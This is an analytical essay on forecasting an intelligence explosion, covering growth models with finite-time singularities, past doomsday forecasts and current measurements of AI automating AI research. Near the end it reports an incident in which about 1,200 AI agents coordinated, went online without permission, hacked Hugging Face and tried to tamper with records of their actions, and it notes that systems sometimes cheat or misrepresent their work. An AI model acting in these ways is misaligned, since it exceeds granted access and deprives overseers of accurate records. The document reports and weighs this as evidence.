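While A is small, the bracket is almost exactly 1, so the two equations are nearly the same. Solving the rival equation gives the following values.

| Time | Without a ceiling | With a ceiling of 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.997 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.78 | 2 per cent |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69.8 | 30 per cent |
| 1 | Infinite | 184.5 | Infinite |
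| 1.01 | No value | 984 | – |

If t = 1 is ten years away, the curves differ by about 0.1 per cent after five years and by 2 per cent after nine. The gap reaches 10 per cent only in the last four months, when capability is about 30 times its starting value. No current AI test measures capability to within 2 per cent, so nobody could tell which curve was correct until shortly before t = 1.

The model without a ceiling is still useful. It correctly predicts a 30-fold rise, and its date for the rest of the rise is nearly right, since the curve with a ceiling passes 500 at t = 1.005. Ord defends such models on these grounds, arguing that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time but over a very large range of capability, and that it succeeds if it predicts that range better than an equally simple model such as an exponential.

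But the model cannot predict how far AI will rise. A ceiling of a million would affect the early data even less than a ceiling of 1,000, yet allow a final level a thousand times higher. A low ceiling is easier to detect. If it were 10, capability at t = 0.5 would be about 1.77 instead of 2, a gap of 12 per cent that a reasonably good test might reveal. So measurements can gradually rule out ceilings close to the present level, but they provide very little evidence about ceilings far above it.

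### What local measurements can show

Researchers often express the strength of the feedback as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. In dA/dt = kA^r, the elasticity of progress with respect to capability is r. Measuring an elasticity above 1 now would not by itself justify forecasting an infinity.

Ord denies this when the form of f(A) is unknown, because the blow-up condition depends on the total time A takes to rise from its present level to infinity, and measurements cover only a small part of that range. On the curve with a ceiling of 1,000, for example, the elasticity is 1.99 when A is 10 and stays above 1 until A reaches 500. If dA/dt = A log A, the elasticity is above 1 whenever A is above 1, but A never reaches infinity at a finite date. Even an elasticity above 1 at every level does not guarantee super-exponential growth. If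 dA/dt = 2A − 1 and A starts at 1, the elasticity is always above 1, but the growth rate only rises from 1 towards 2 per unit of time, so growth ends up close to exponential.

Low readings can mislead as well. Suppose that:

dA/dt = √A + A²/1,000,000

A takes about 18 units of time to rise from 1 to 100. Over that range the A² term contributes at most 0.1 per cent of the growth, so anyone who measured the elasticity would get about 0.5 and expect progress to keep slowing in percentage terms. But the A² term becomes the larger one once A passes 10,000, and A reaches infinity at about t = 240.

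Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below 1 as limited evidence against it. This is reasonable, because a strange equation like the two-term one should get a low prior probability unless there is a reason for the change at 10,000.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that elasticities are constant. They think AI research may go through temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training a model consists of two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that process fell to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Measurements made during the spurt might show a strong acceleration that was about to end.

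*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement as a feedback loop with a delay, which amplifies small gains above a certain threshold. Crossing that threshold does not by itself mean that capability will grow forever. According to the paper, rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of having crossed it. Progress may be fast below the threshold simply because a lot of research is going on.

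Kendiukhov observes that the present growth rate fits any assumption about how progress depends on the engineer's intelligence, because one can always choose the constant k to match. While people do nearly all the research, the engineers' ability hardly changes, so the data can't show how progress depends on it. He hopes AI will take over the research gradually, so that people can observe the new pattern before AI equals human engineers.

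A forecaster who is willing to assume a power law can do much more. Two growth rates, g₁ and g₂, measured at capabilities A₁ and A₂, are then enough to calculate the exponent:

r = 1 + log(g₂/g₁) / log(A₂/A₁)

If the growth rate rises from 30 to 36 per cent a year while capability rises tenfold, r is about 1.08 and A becomes infinite 35 years after the later measurement. If the later rate was actually six percentage points higher, at 42 per cent, A becomes infinite after 16 years, and if it was six points lower, at 30 per cent, A never does. Ord objects more generally that measurements of intelligence are rough, and that tiny differences have huge consequences near the borderline between kinds of growth.

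Assumptions about physical limits can settle more than extra data can. If every loop takes at least some minimum time and adds a finite amount, singular growth is impossible whatever the elasticity is today. A ceiling on capability also rules it out. Evidence for either limit would come from engineering and physics, such as how quickly a factory can make a new chip. Ord recommends tracking how far and how quickly generation times can fall, as well as how the elasticity is changing. No comparable evidence could confirm that growth will reach infinity, because that would require knowing f(A) at every level up to infinity. Forecasting only a thousandfold rise requires knowing f(A) only up to a thousand times the present level.

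### No agreed scale

So far A has been "some measure" of capability, but the choice of measure can change the kind of growth. Some researchers treat intelligence as performance across many tasks, while François Chollet, an AI researcher, treats it as how efficiently a system learns new ones. Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still need a way to decide how far apart the systems are.

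Even in chess, where everyone agrees on who is better, whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. A difference of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year. Its Elo rating rises at a steady rate, while its odds of winning rise exponentially, by 33 per cent a year. Its expected score rises more and more slowly, from 0.5 at the start to 0.91 after eight years and 0.99 after sixteen.

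A forecast of super-exponential growth has the same weakness, because taking the logarithm of a scale can turn it into slower growth. Growth towards an infinity is more robust. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposed that computer speed V is the exponential of the world's knowledge W, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. In suitable units, the solution is:

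V = 1/(1 − t) and W = −log(1 − t)

Knowledge grows far more slowly than speed. When speed has risen a millionfold, knowledge has risen from 0 to only about 14. But both become infinite at t = 1. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. He shows that if one of two similar measures becomes infinite, the other always does too.

When two measures of the same progress are not similar, one can become infinite while the other stays finite. The odds of winning can rise without limit, but the expected score can never exceed 1, so if the odds became infinite on some date, the score would be 1. Ord's example of the mean time between failures can behave the same way. Suppose an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake in any hour of work, and this falls steadily to zero over ten months. The mean time between failures is then about 10 hours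 at the start, 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine months, and infinite after ten. These values follow the hyperbola in the worked example, multiplied by ten, although the error rate has only fallen in a straight line.

Ord compares this to the coordinate singularity at the edge of a black hole, because the infinity disappears if we measure the system's reliability instead. He adds that METR's time horizon is similar. If it became infinite, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Perfect reliability also wouldn't necessarily shorten the loops of AI research, because the time horizon measures how long AI can work without failing, not how fast it works.

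The mean time between failures could really become infinite in a single step, if one successful redesign removed the last source of error. Ord's theorem does not exclude this, because it assumes that each loop adds a finite amount. Ord therefore warns against drawing dramatic conclusions from a single measure that rises sharply, especially a narrow one.

Researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence as a whole that, like the Kretschmann scalar, is the same in all coordinates, but a few quantities do not depend on the scale used to measure capability. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, one elasticity connects the efficiency of algorithms to capability, and another connects capability to research effort. Squaring the capability scale doubles one elasticity and halves the other, but their product, which determines whether the feedback loop accelerates, stays the same. Generation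 times are also independent of the scale, since researchers can measure them with a calendar.

### How far the comparison with physics holds

Physicists often treat an infinity in a model as a sign that something missing from the model must take over, and Ord suggests treating the infinities in growth models the same way. The equations support the comparison, since those for light rays in Penrose's theorem and for the electric force near the Landau pole have the same form as dA/dt = A².

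The equations for a breaking drop have much stronger evidence behind them than the growth models do. Eggers could predict how the neck of a drop shrinks because the Navier–Stokes equations had already matched experiments on many other flows, and because people can measure viscosity and surface tension in separate experiments. His formula had no constant that he could adjust to fit the photographs. Nobody has derived the exponent r from a similarly well-tested law. Economists estimate λ and β from the history of human research, and applying those values to machines assumes that machines would do research in much the same way. If a forecaster instead fits r to the record of AI progress, that record is no longer an independent test of the model.

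Forecasters also have no equivalent of the size of molecules, from which physicists can estimate roughly where the equations for a drop will fail. Ord lists many possible ceilings for AI, including the limits of intelligence itself, available energy and matter, silicon chips, neural networks and training data, as well as weaknesses in the system that starts the process. These ceilings could be enormously far apart, and nobody knows which would come first. Genewein and colleagues likewise say it is unknown at what point friction will slow the automation of AI research.

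Another problem with Johansen and Sornette's comparison to phase transitions is that an intelligence explosion would probably happen only once, whereas physicists can compare critical points in many substances and repeat each experiment. Even if the approach to an intelligence explosion followed a power law, researchers would have no earlier cases to show that the exponent was typical or that the change would come near the calculated date.

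Even if no real quantity can become infinite, t* is the latest time up to which the model could be right. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the model's error stayed below 10 per cent until t = 0.97 because the ceiling was far above the starting level. A model of AI might also fail that late, or it might fail at t = 0.1 because developers ran out of chips, and its equation would be the same in either case.

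## Past forecasts of infinite growth and what happened

Long before anyone measured AI progress, researchers fitted growth equations like these to world population and economic output. The best-known model predicted that the population would become infinite in November 2026. People could check its predictions along the way, and it failed decades before that date.

### An infinite population by 2026

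Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. The three researchers suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population might master its environment better and so grow faster. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with the population N, in proportion to N^(1/k), and chose the constants that fitted the estimates best:

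N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year and k is 0.99, so the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. The formula typically missed the population estimates by about 7 per cent. The predicted date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way, so the exact day in the paper's full title, "Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", was a joke. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

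Von Foerster and his coauthors did not expect the population to become infinite. The paper's subtitle limits the forecast to the case in which population keeps growing as it had for two thousand years. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster used the equation to get attention for his warning about accelerating growth. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold population steady by reducing the average family to just over two children. Von Foerster and his coauthors also ran the formula backwards and found that the first human would have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began. They explained that the formula assumes people who can communicate, so it should not apply that far back.

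According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, the demographer Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most of his colleagues had taken the paper for a joke. Von Foerster and his co-authors suggested that Coale ask a physicist for help with the equations.

### When the curve failed

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' estimates of mid-year population, in billions. The third column gives a simple alternative projection, which starts from the actual population in 1960 and grows at a constant 1.49 per cent a year, the formula's growth rate for 1960.

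| Year | 1960 formula | Constant growth from 1960 | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.4 | 7.9 |

For more than 30 years, the world had slightly more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a letter in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The formula's prediction overtook the actual population at about that time.

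The problem showed much earlier in the growth rate. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives the years in which population passed each billion. It rose from 3 to 4 billion between 1960 and 1974, growing by about 2.1 per cent a year when the formula required about 1.7. It reached 5 billion in 1987, growing by 1.7 per cent a year instead of the required 2.1, and 6 billion in 1999, growing by 1.5 per cent instead of 2.9. The formula required the rate to rise every year, but it peaked around 1970 and then fell. The total stayed above the curve for another two decades only because population had grown so fast in the 1960s.

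Researchers disagree about when the trend ended, partly because they look at different quantities. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the start of the growing divergence to the late 1970s, whereas Yakovenko dates the slowdown to about 2000. He plots one divided by the population, which falls in a straight line to zero at the singularity if growth is hyperbolic. The data stay close to a straight line from about 1800 to 2000 and then bend away from it.

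By 2010, the formula's estimate was too high even with the singularity at the late end of the stated range, in 2032. With that date and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives 8.4 billion people for 2010, which is 20 per cent too high, and 15.5 billion for 2020.

Anyone in 1960 could also have calculated the latest date by which the formula had to fail. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age. If every one of them had a baby each year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25 per cent a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from late 2022, when it gives a population of about 46 billion. This limit was correct but far too late, because birth rates fell for other reasons half a century earlier.

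A month before 13 November 2026, the formula gave a world population of more than 2 trillion, but about 8.3 billion people were alive, so the forecast had clearly failed before the date arrived. The Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* announced a two-day meeting in Vienna to mark the date, on the value and the nonsense of such predictions.

### Moving the date

A modeller can refit a curve after its forecast fails. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the model, suggests moving the singularity to about 2100 and changing the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17, which still gives a reasonable fit. If someone does this whenever the data disagree with the curve, no population figure can refute the model. Each new curve is a new forecast, and only data collected after the change can test it.

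Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that their predicted date was fairly stable. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko's results suggest the date is less stable. Using estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE, he found that growth up to 1700 fits a curve with a singularity in 3130, while growth from 1700 to 2000 fits a much steeper curve with a singularity in 2030. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. On his figures, a forecaster in 1700 would have put the singularity about 1,100 years too late, because nothing in the earlier data showed that growth was about to speed up.

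*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) offers a derivation of von Foerster's formula that starts from a growth rate proportional to e^(Ky), where y is the population and K is a positive constant. It replaces this factor with 1 + Ky, a good approximation when Ky is small, and obtains a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The paper notes that the approximation fails as the singularity approaches, but it has already failed by the time the curve resembles von Foerster's hyperbola, which happens only when Ky is much larger than 1. The original factor is also larger than 1 + Ky, so restoring it would make growth faster and the curve would reach infinity sooner.

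### From people to output

The economist Michael Kremer gave a clearer reason for accelerating growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, more people produce more inventions, which allow the land to feed more people. Kremer used population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and found that each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher.

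He also tested the idea without relying on a singularity. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have been more densely populated by about 1500. They broadly were, and the people on Flinders Island had died out. A dense Tasmania and an empty Eurasia would have been strong evidence against the theory.

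The population growth rate no longer rises with population. If the earlier relation still held, today's 8 billion people would be increasing by about 4 per cent a year, but the actual rate is below 1 per cent. Kremer knew that growth had already slowed, and a fuller version of his model allowed for people having fewer children as they become richer. The slowdown therefore refutes the simple version, but larger populations may still produce more ideas than smaller ones.

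Some forecasters of an intelligence explosion argue that AI could restore the broken link between wealth and the number of researchers. Richer people have fewer children, but a richer company can buy more chips and run more artificial researchers, as in Solomonoff's model. If that is right, the end of hyperbolic population growth is not direct evidence against an explosion in AI, but neither is the long acceleration before 1970 direct evidence for one, because it depended on human births and human inventors. A forecaster who uses the historical record to support a model should include the last 50 years.

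Johansen and Sornette applied the same mathematics to the economy. They used population and world output from year 0 to 1998 and several stock-market indices, one of which went back to 1790. Population and output both fitted growth towards a singularity in 2052, plus or minus ten years. They reached this date by adding oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches. Without the oscillations, the best fit for population put the singularity in 2078. They acknowledged that many curves fitted almost equally well, and that simple fits to such noisy data did not determine the date reliably.

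Their curve would have been favoured over an exponential if growth kept accelerating until shortly before 2052. Instead, population growth has kept slowing, and growth in world output has not sped up. They had partly allowed for this, because they knew population growth had peaked in 1970 and suggested that the change to a new regime might already have begun.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 with a model in which growth tends to accelerate but random shocks can speed it up or slow it down. The model therefore gives a range of futures instead of a single curve. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman did not take this literally, but saw it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of fairly steady growth suggests.

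A few years of slow growth cannot refute a model with random shocks, but they can make it less probable. World output grew by roughly 3 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025. If output followed a smooth hyperbola, varying inversely with the square of the time left until 2047, it would have grown by 9 per cent in 2025. Roodman's model allows slower growth than this for a time, so the shortfall is weaker evidence against it. Even a finite output at the end of 2047 would be weak evidence against the model. That result has a probability of about one half under the model and 1 if infinite output is impossible, so the likelihood ratio would be only 2 to 1. Growth rates in the years before 2047 could provide stronger evidence.

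In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming singularity, which he defined as a sharp rise in economic growth as computers take over more of production. If computers and software can easily replace labour, their falling price should shift income from workers to the owners of capital, and productivity should grow ever faster. He tested several such predictions, mainly with US data, and most of the results were negative. Capital's share of income had been rising, as the theory predicts, but so slowly that he put a singularity many decades away.

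Rapidly accelerating productivity would have counted against his conclusion that no singularity was near, but American productivity has since grown by about 2 per cent a year, a historically ordinary rate. People can repeat his tests as new figures appear, but the tests might give little warning if AI first sped up research inside a few companies and affected the wider economy only later.

### Counting milestones

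Some writers find the same acceleration in the whole history of life. They list major events, such as the origin of life, the first mammals, the invention of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and measure the time between them. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives the rate of such events per year as 2.054 / (2029 − t) for one list of 27 milestones and 1.886 / (2027 − t) for another list of 20, where t is the calendar year.

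These formulas can be tested. From 2020, the first gives about three new milestones by the end of 2026, and the second gives about eight by late November 2026. It is hard to name eight events since 2020 that rank with the Industrial Revolution, so the second formula looks wrong. A supporter could still count the arrival of capable chatbots as two or three milestones, because there is no agreed rule for what counts. Events also tend to look more important to the people who lived through them, which could produce an apparent acceleration in any century. The test would be better if someone who did not know the formula chose the events by a published rule.

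Bellina and colleagues attribute the acceleration to combining existing things into new ones. If every pair of elements can produce something new, growth is hyperbolic, as with population. If any number of elements can combine, the rate of new events becomes hyperbolic instead. But the same mechanism need not lead to a singularity. American patents combine technologies, which the patent office labels with codes. The number of codes grew linearly until about 1980, and the number of patents grew only exponentially. So a forecast that AI will recombine ideas into better AI is not enough to show that growth will be hyperbolic, because growth also depends on how quickly new elements arrive and how many combinations people or machines can try.

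### A refutation or a change of regime?

When growth does not become infinite at the predicted time, critics usually say the model was wrong. Its defenders can reply that the prediction correctly marked a change of regime, the point at which the old pattern of growth had to give way to another. Johansen and Sornette interpret singularities this way.

No population can become infinite, so the growth pattern had to end by the date of the singularity, and its ending doesn't count as a success for the model. The model could be credited if it correctly predicted that the pattern would last until close to that date, or what would replace it.

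By that standard, the 1960 forecast fails. The growth rate began to fall ten years after the paper appeared and more than half a century before the date in its title. Von Foerster and colleagues recommended smaller families, and the average woman now has only slightly more than two children, but recommending a change is not the same as predicting it. Someone could also defend the paper by pointing out that its subtitle assumes population keeps growing as before, which it did not. This defense keeps the conditional statement from being refuted, but only by reducing it to arithmetic. The paper's claim about the cause of growth still fails for recent decades, because population has doubled since the early 1970s while its growth rate has more than halved.

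Johansen and Sornette are clearer about the date of the change they forecast than about what the change will be. They discuss several scenarios, and almost any slowdown, crisis or invention could count as a transition that may have started in 1970 and centres on 2052. They describe the 80 years between those dates as only 4 per cent of the period they studied, but 80 years is about a human lifetime. Bellina and colleagues give an example of how easily a predicted date can seem to match a real event. One model of economic growth had a singularity in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, and they regard this as a coincidence.

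Yakovenko makes a much riskier prediction, replacing the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. His curve has population growing by about 30 million in 2026, but the UN's figure is about 70 million, and its main projection has population rising until the 2080s. His forecast is probably wrong, but people will be able to tell within a few years.

A forecast about house prices was more successful. Sornette and Cauwels recall that in June 2005 Sornette's group published a warning that the American housing market would change radically by mid-2006. Prices peaked early in 2006 and then fell steeply. The warning specified the market and the timing in advance, but it would have been better if it had also said how far prices would fall.

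How impressive this was depends on how often such a change happens anyway. The group's chart of American house prices from 1974 to 2014 shows three corrections, or about one every 13 years. If the model gave an 80 per cent chance of a turn within the year, and a rival forecaster used only that average rate, the result would favour the model by about 10 to 1. A rival who simply expected prices to fall after an unusually fast rise would do much better than one who used only the average. The group's other warnings matter too, because it monitors more than 25,000 financial series. If it gave 100 warnings that each had a one in 13 chance of coming true by luck, about eight would.

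Bellina and colleagues object that the date of a singularity has almost nothing to do with when growth will slow down, because the equations leave out whatever will eventually limit growth, such as a shortage of resources. This is a strong objection to inferring a change of regime from the population curve. It is weaker for a financial bubble, because Sornette and Cauwels explain how the growth leads to its own end. In their account, investors buy because others are buying, so as the price rises faster, it depends less on what the asset is worth, and a small shock can more easily start a rush to sell.

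If a forecaster fits AI progress with a curve that becomes infinite in 2035 and says only that something will change around then, the forecast predicts almost nothing. A testable forecast could be that the growth rate of a named measure will keep rising until at least 2033 and then fall by half within two years. If the growth rate stopped rising in 2029, this forecast would clearly have failed, six years before the date when the curve becomes infinite.

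## What present measurements of AI progress can test

A forecast can name a measure and a date and still be impossible to check for years. Two forecasters might, for example, expect the same test scores through 2033 and disagree only about 2034. Critics sometimes call such forecasts unfalsifiable. But researchers have begun to measure parts of the feedback loop that an explosion would need, including how much research AI already does and how much each improvement helps with the next.

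### Forecasts that agree until late

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to the book, AI systems trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. This forecast is about what machines will want rather than how fast they will improve, but it raises the same problem as a late forecast of an explosion.

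Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, ask only that predictions about a superintelligent machine follow from a theory with evidence behind it. They say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing superintelligent machine. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the evidence is against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, because millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. This is hard to reconcile with their complaint that the theory is unfalsifiable. The absence of plots counts against the theory only if it predicts that today's systems would plot, and in that case it is falsifiable. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the theory seemed to predict something until the results came in. They accuse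 Yudkowsky and Soares of claiming after each surprise that their theory had allowed for it.

A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable, but that a logical argument can still give people reason to expect it. Häggström makes the same point about deduction. Researchers should therefore test the argument's premises separately, for example by checking how often today's systems acquire goals that their developers did not intend.

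Defenders of late forecasts can also argue that rival forecasts have the same problem. Suppose Clara expects an explosion in 2034, David expects AI progress to stall that year, and they agree about everything before then. Nothing that happens before 2034 can favour either forecast, so David's is as untestable for now as Clara's. A critic may object that falsifiability is not symmetric, because a single explosion would refute "there will never be an explosion", but no amount of waiting can refute "there will be an explosion some day".

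Both sides are right, but about different things. Popper's falsifiability is a property of a single claim, whereas a likelihood ratio compares two forecasts, so evidence that favours one counts equally against the other. The ratio between Clara's forecast and David's is 1 for anything observed before 2034, so evidence from before then can't favour either forecast over the other.

A forecast that gives no date can still lose support if it comes with probabilities. Suppose one person gives an explosion a 10 per cent chance each year and another gives it no chance. A year without an explosion favours the second person's forecast by 10 to 9, and ten such years favour it by nearly 3 to 1. An explosion in any year would refute it.

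A theory that predicts a late event usually predicts earlier ones too. In 1993 astronomers predicted that Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 would hit Jupiter in July 1994, and the same calculations gave its position on every night before then. Sometimes the end is easier to predict than the path. An ice cube in a warm kitchen will melt, and although nobody can predict its exact shape after ten minutes, there should be some water by then. A forecast of an intelligence explosion also includes a mechanism, so its supporters ought to be able to say what the early stages would look like.

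A forecaster who became more confident of an intelligence explosion because chatbots succeeded should have become less confident if chatbots had failed. That forecaster is treating the theory as testable, even while saying that present events can't test it. The same applies to sceptics who feel vindicated whenever progress slows.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that could have tested the views of Yudkowsky and his critics. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. Yudkowsky and Soares could see this as an early sign of what they fear. Barnett and colleagues could reply that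 cheating is a very human vice and that the agents were not trying to kill anyone. To judge how strongly the incident favours either side, we would need the probability each side gave to such an event beforehand.

### How much of the research AI does

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This is a strong version of the speed-up claim, but it does not involve any infinity. In 2022, Bengio had found no scientific basis for predicting the pace of AI. He and his co-authors now say that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible.

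The focus here is on explosions driven by software, because better software can be used in research immediately, whereas better chips usually have to wait years for factories. If such an explosion is under way, AI should first do a growing share of AI research, and company reports are consistent with this. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's paper summary *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

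These figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure the share of work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The figure for code is even less direct, because programming is only part of research. If programming used to take up 30 per cent of researchers' time and AI now does 80 per cent of it instantly, research would go about 1.3 times as fast.

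The rise in the automated share of work from 1 to 26 per cent in five months also looks more explosive than it is. The ratio of automated to other work rose 35-fold, from 1:99 to 26:74. Another 35-fold rise over the next five months would bring the share to about 92 per cent, and it could never exceed 100 per cent. Use of a good new spreadsheet program could spread through an accounting firm along the same curve, even if the program did nothing to improve later ones.

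So this evidence does little to distinguish an explosion from AI steadily becoming a useful tool. It can still raise the probability of an explosion by counting against a third possibility, that AI is useless for research. Suppose that in 2024 someone gave these three views the probabilities in the table, which also shows how likely a share above 20 per cent by 2026 would be under each view.

| View | Probability in 2024 | Chance of a share above 20 per cent | Probability afterwards |
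|---|---|---|---|
| AI is no use for research | 50 per cent | 2 per cent | 3 per cent |
| AI is a useful tool and progress stays steady | 40 per cent | 60 per cent | 73 per cent |
| An explosion is coming | 10 per cent | 80 per cent | 24 per cent |

The evidence more than doubles the probability of an explosion, but it favours an explosion over steady progress by a likelihood ratio of only 4 to 3. Supporters and sceptics can therefore both truthfully cite it in support of their views.

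What the machines improve also matters. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes between systems that make AI models more efficient and systems that make research more efficient. Only the second kind reduces the resources needed for the next discovery. Self-improving systems have done well at coding and some other tasks, but according to the paper it is unclear how well they can improve the efficiency of frontier research.

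Today's systems also fail in ways that may not show up in a simple count of completed work. Chan and colleagues report that the systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent what they have done, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### Returns to research effort

Suppose AI did all the research. Better software would let more artificial researchers run on the same chips, but each further improvement would be harder to find. Chan and colleagues compare these two effects using the returns to research effort. In Jones's model, this is λ/β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They call this ratio r, but it differs from the exponent r in dA/dt = kA^r, although 1 is the threshold for both. If the returns are below 1, progress fades. If they are exactly 1, it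 continues at the same percentage rate, and if they are above 1, it accelerates for as long as they stay above 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns from historical data in three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the returns stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times faster within about 1.5 years.

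The assumption that returns stay constant is demanding. In Jones's model, if programs do the research, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), where A is the efficiency of the software. Even if researchers never duplicate one another's work, so that λ is 1, growth becomes ten times faster only after efficiency rises about 130-fold if returns are 1.9, or a millionfold if they are 1.2. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A forecast of tenfold faster growth therefore assumes constant returns over a smaller range than AI has recently covered if it uses 1.9, but over a far larger range if it uses 1.2.

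The 700-fold gain does not by itself show that an explosion is coming. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year on average while companies were hiring more researchers and buying more chips. It could have grown that fast even if the returns were well below 1, as long as research effort grew quickly enough.

The growing supply of chips also makes it hard to tell how much progress is due to researchers. Suppose the returns to all research inputs together are 1.5, with researchers' work accounting for 60 per cent of the effect and computing power for experiments accounting for the rest. If automation multiplied the researchers but not the chips, the relevant returns would be 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and progress would fade. The same historical data could therefore support a forecast of either accelerating or fading progress, depending on how much of the effect one attributes to researchers.

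A company could run an experiment in which it randomly assigns some research teams extra staff, others extra chips and others better AI assistants, and then compares how much they achieve. This would measure the returns to each resource only near the present level of technology, but it would show more about what causes progress than another year of the historical record.

### How strong the loop is now

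The returns to research effort describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They measure capability with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent.

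Their rough estimate of the actual figure is about 9 per cent since coding agents came into use, so they conclude that the loop is probably still too weak. Because the gains compound, a ten-point rise in capability would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent a point, and about 4 times as productive at 15 per cent.

But the estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and a modest error in those reports could close the gap. Suppose capability rises by eight points and engineers say they now work twice as fast, a speedup of about 9 per cent per point. If they actually work three times as fast, the figure is about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both their data and their model are very uncertain. They also see ample evidence that the figure has recently been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

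Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting closer. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent measurement. Whitfill, who helped estimate the returns to research effort, is one of Cunningham's coauthors. A small group of researchers has produced much of this evidence, so a mistake in their shared assumptions could affect several results at once.

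A reading above 15 per cent would not prove that an explosion had begun, because growth could speed up only slightly, or the reading could fall again after one of the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. A low reading would not rule out a later explosion either, because the figure could keep rising.

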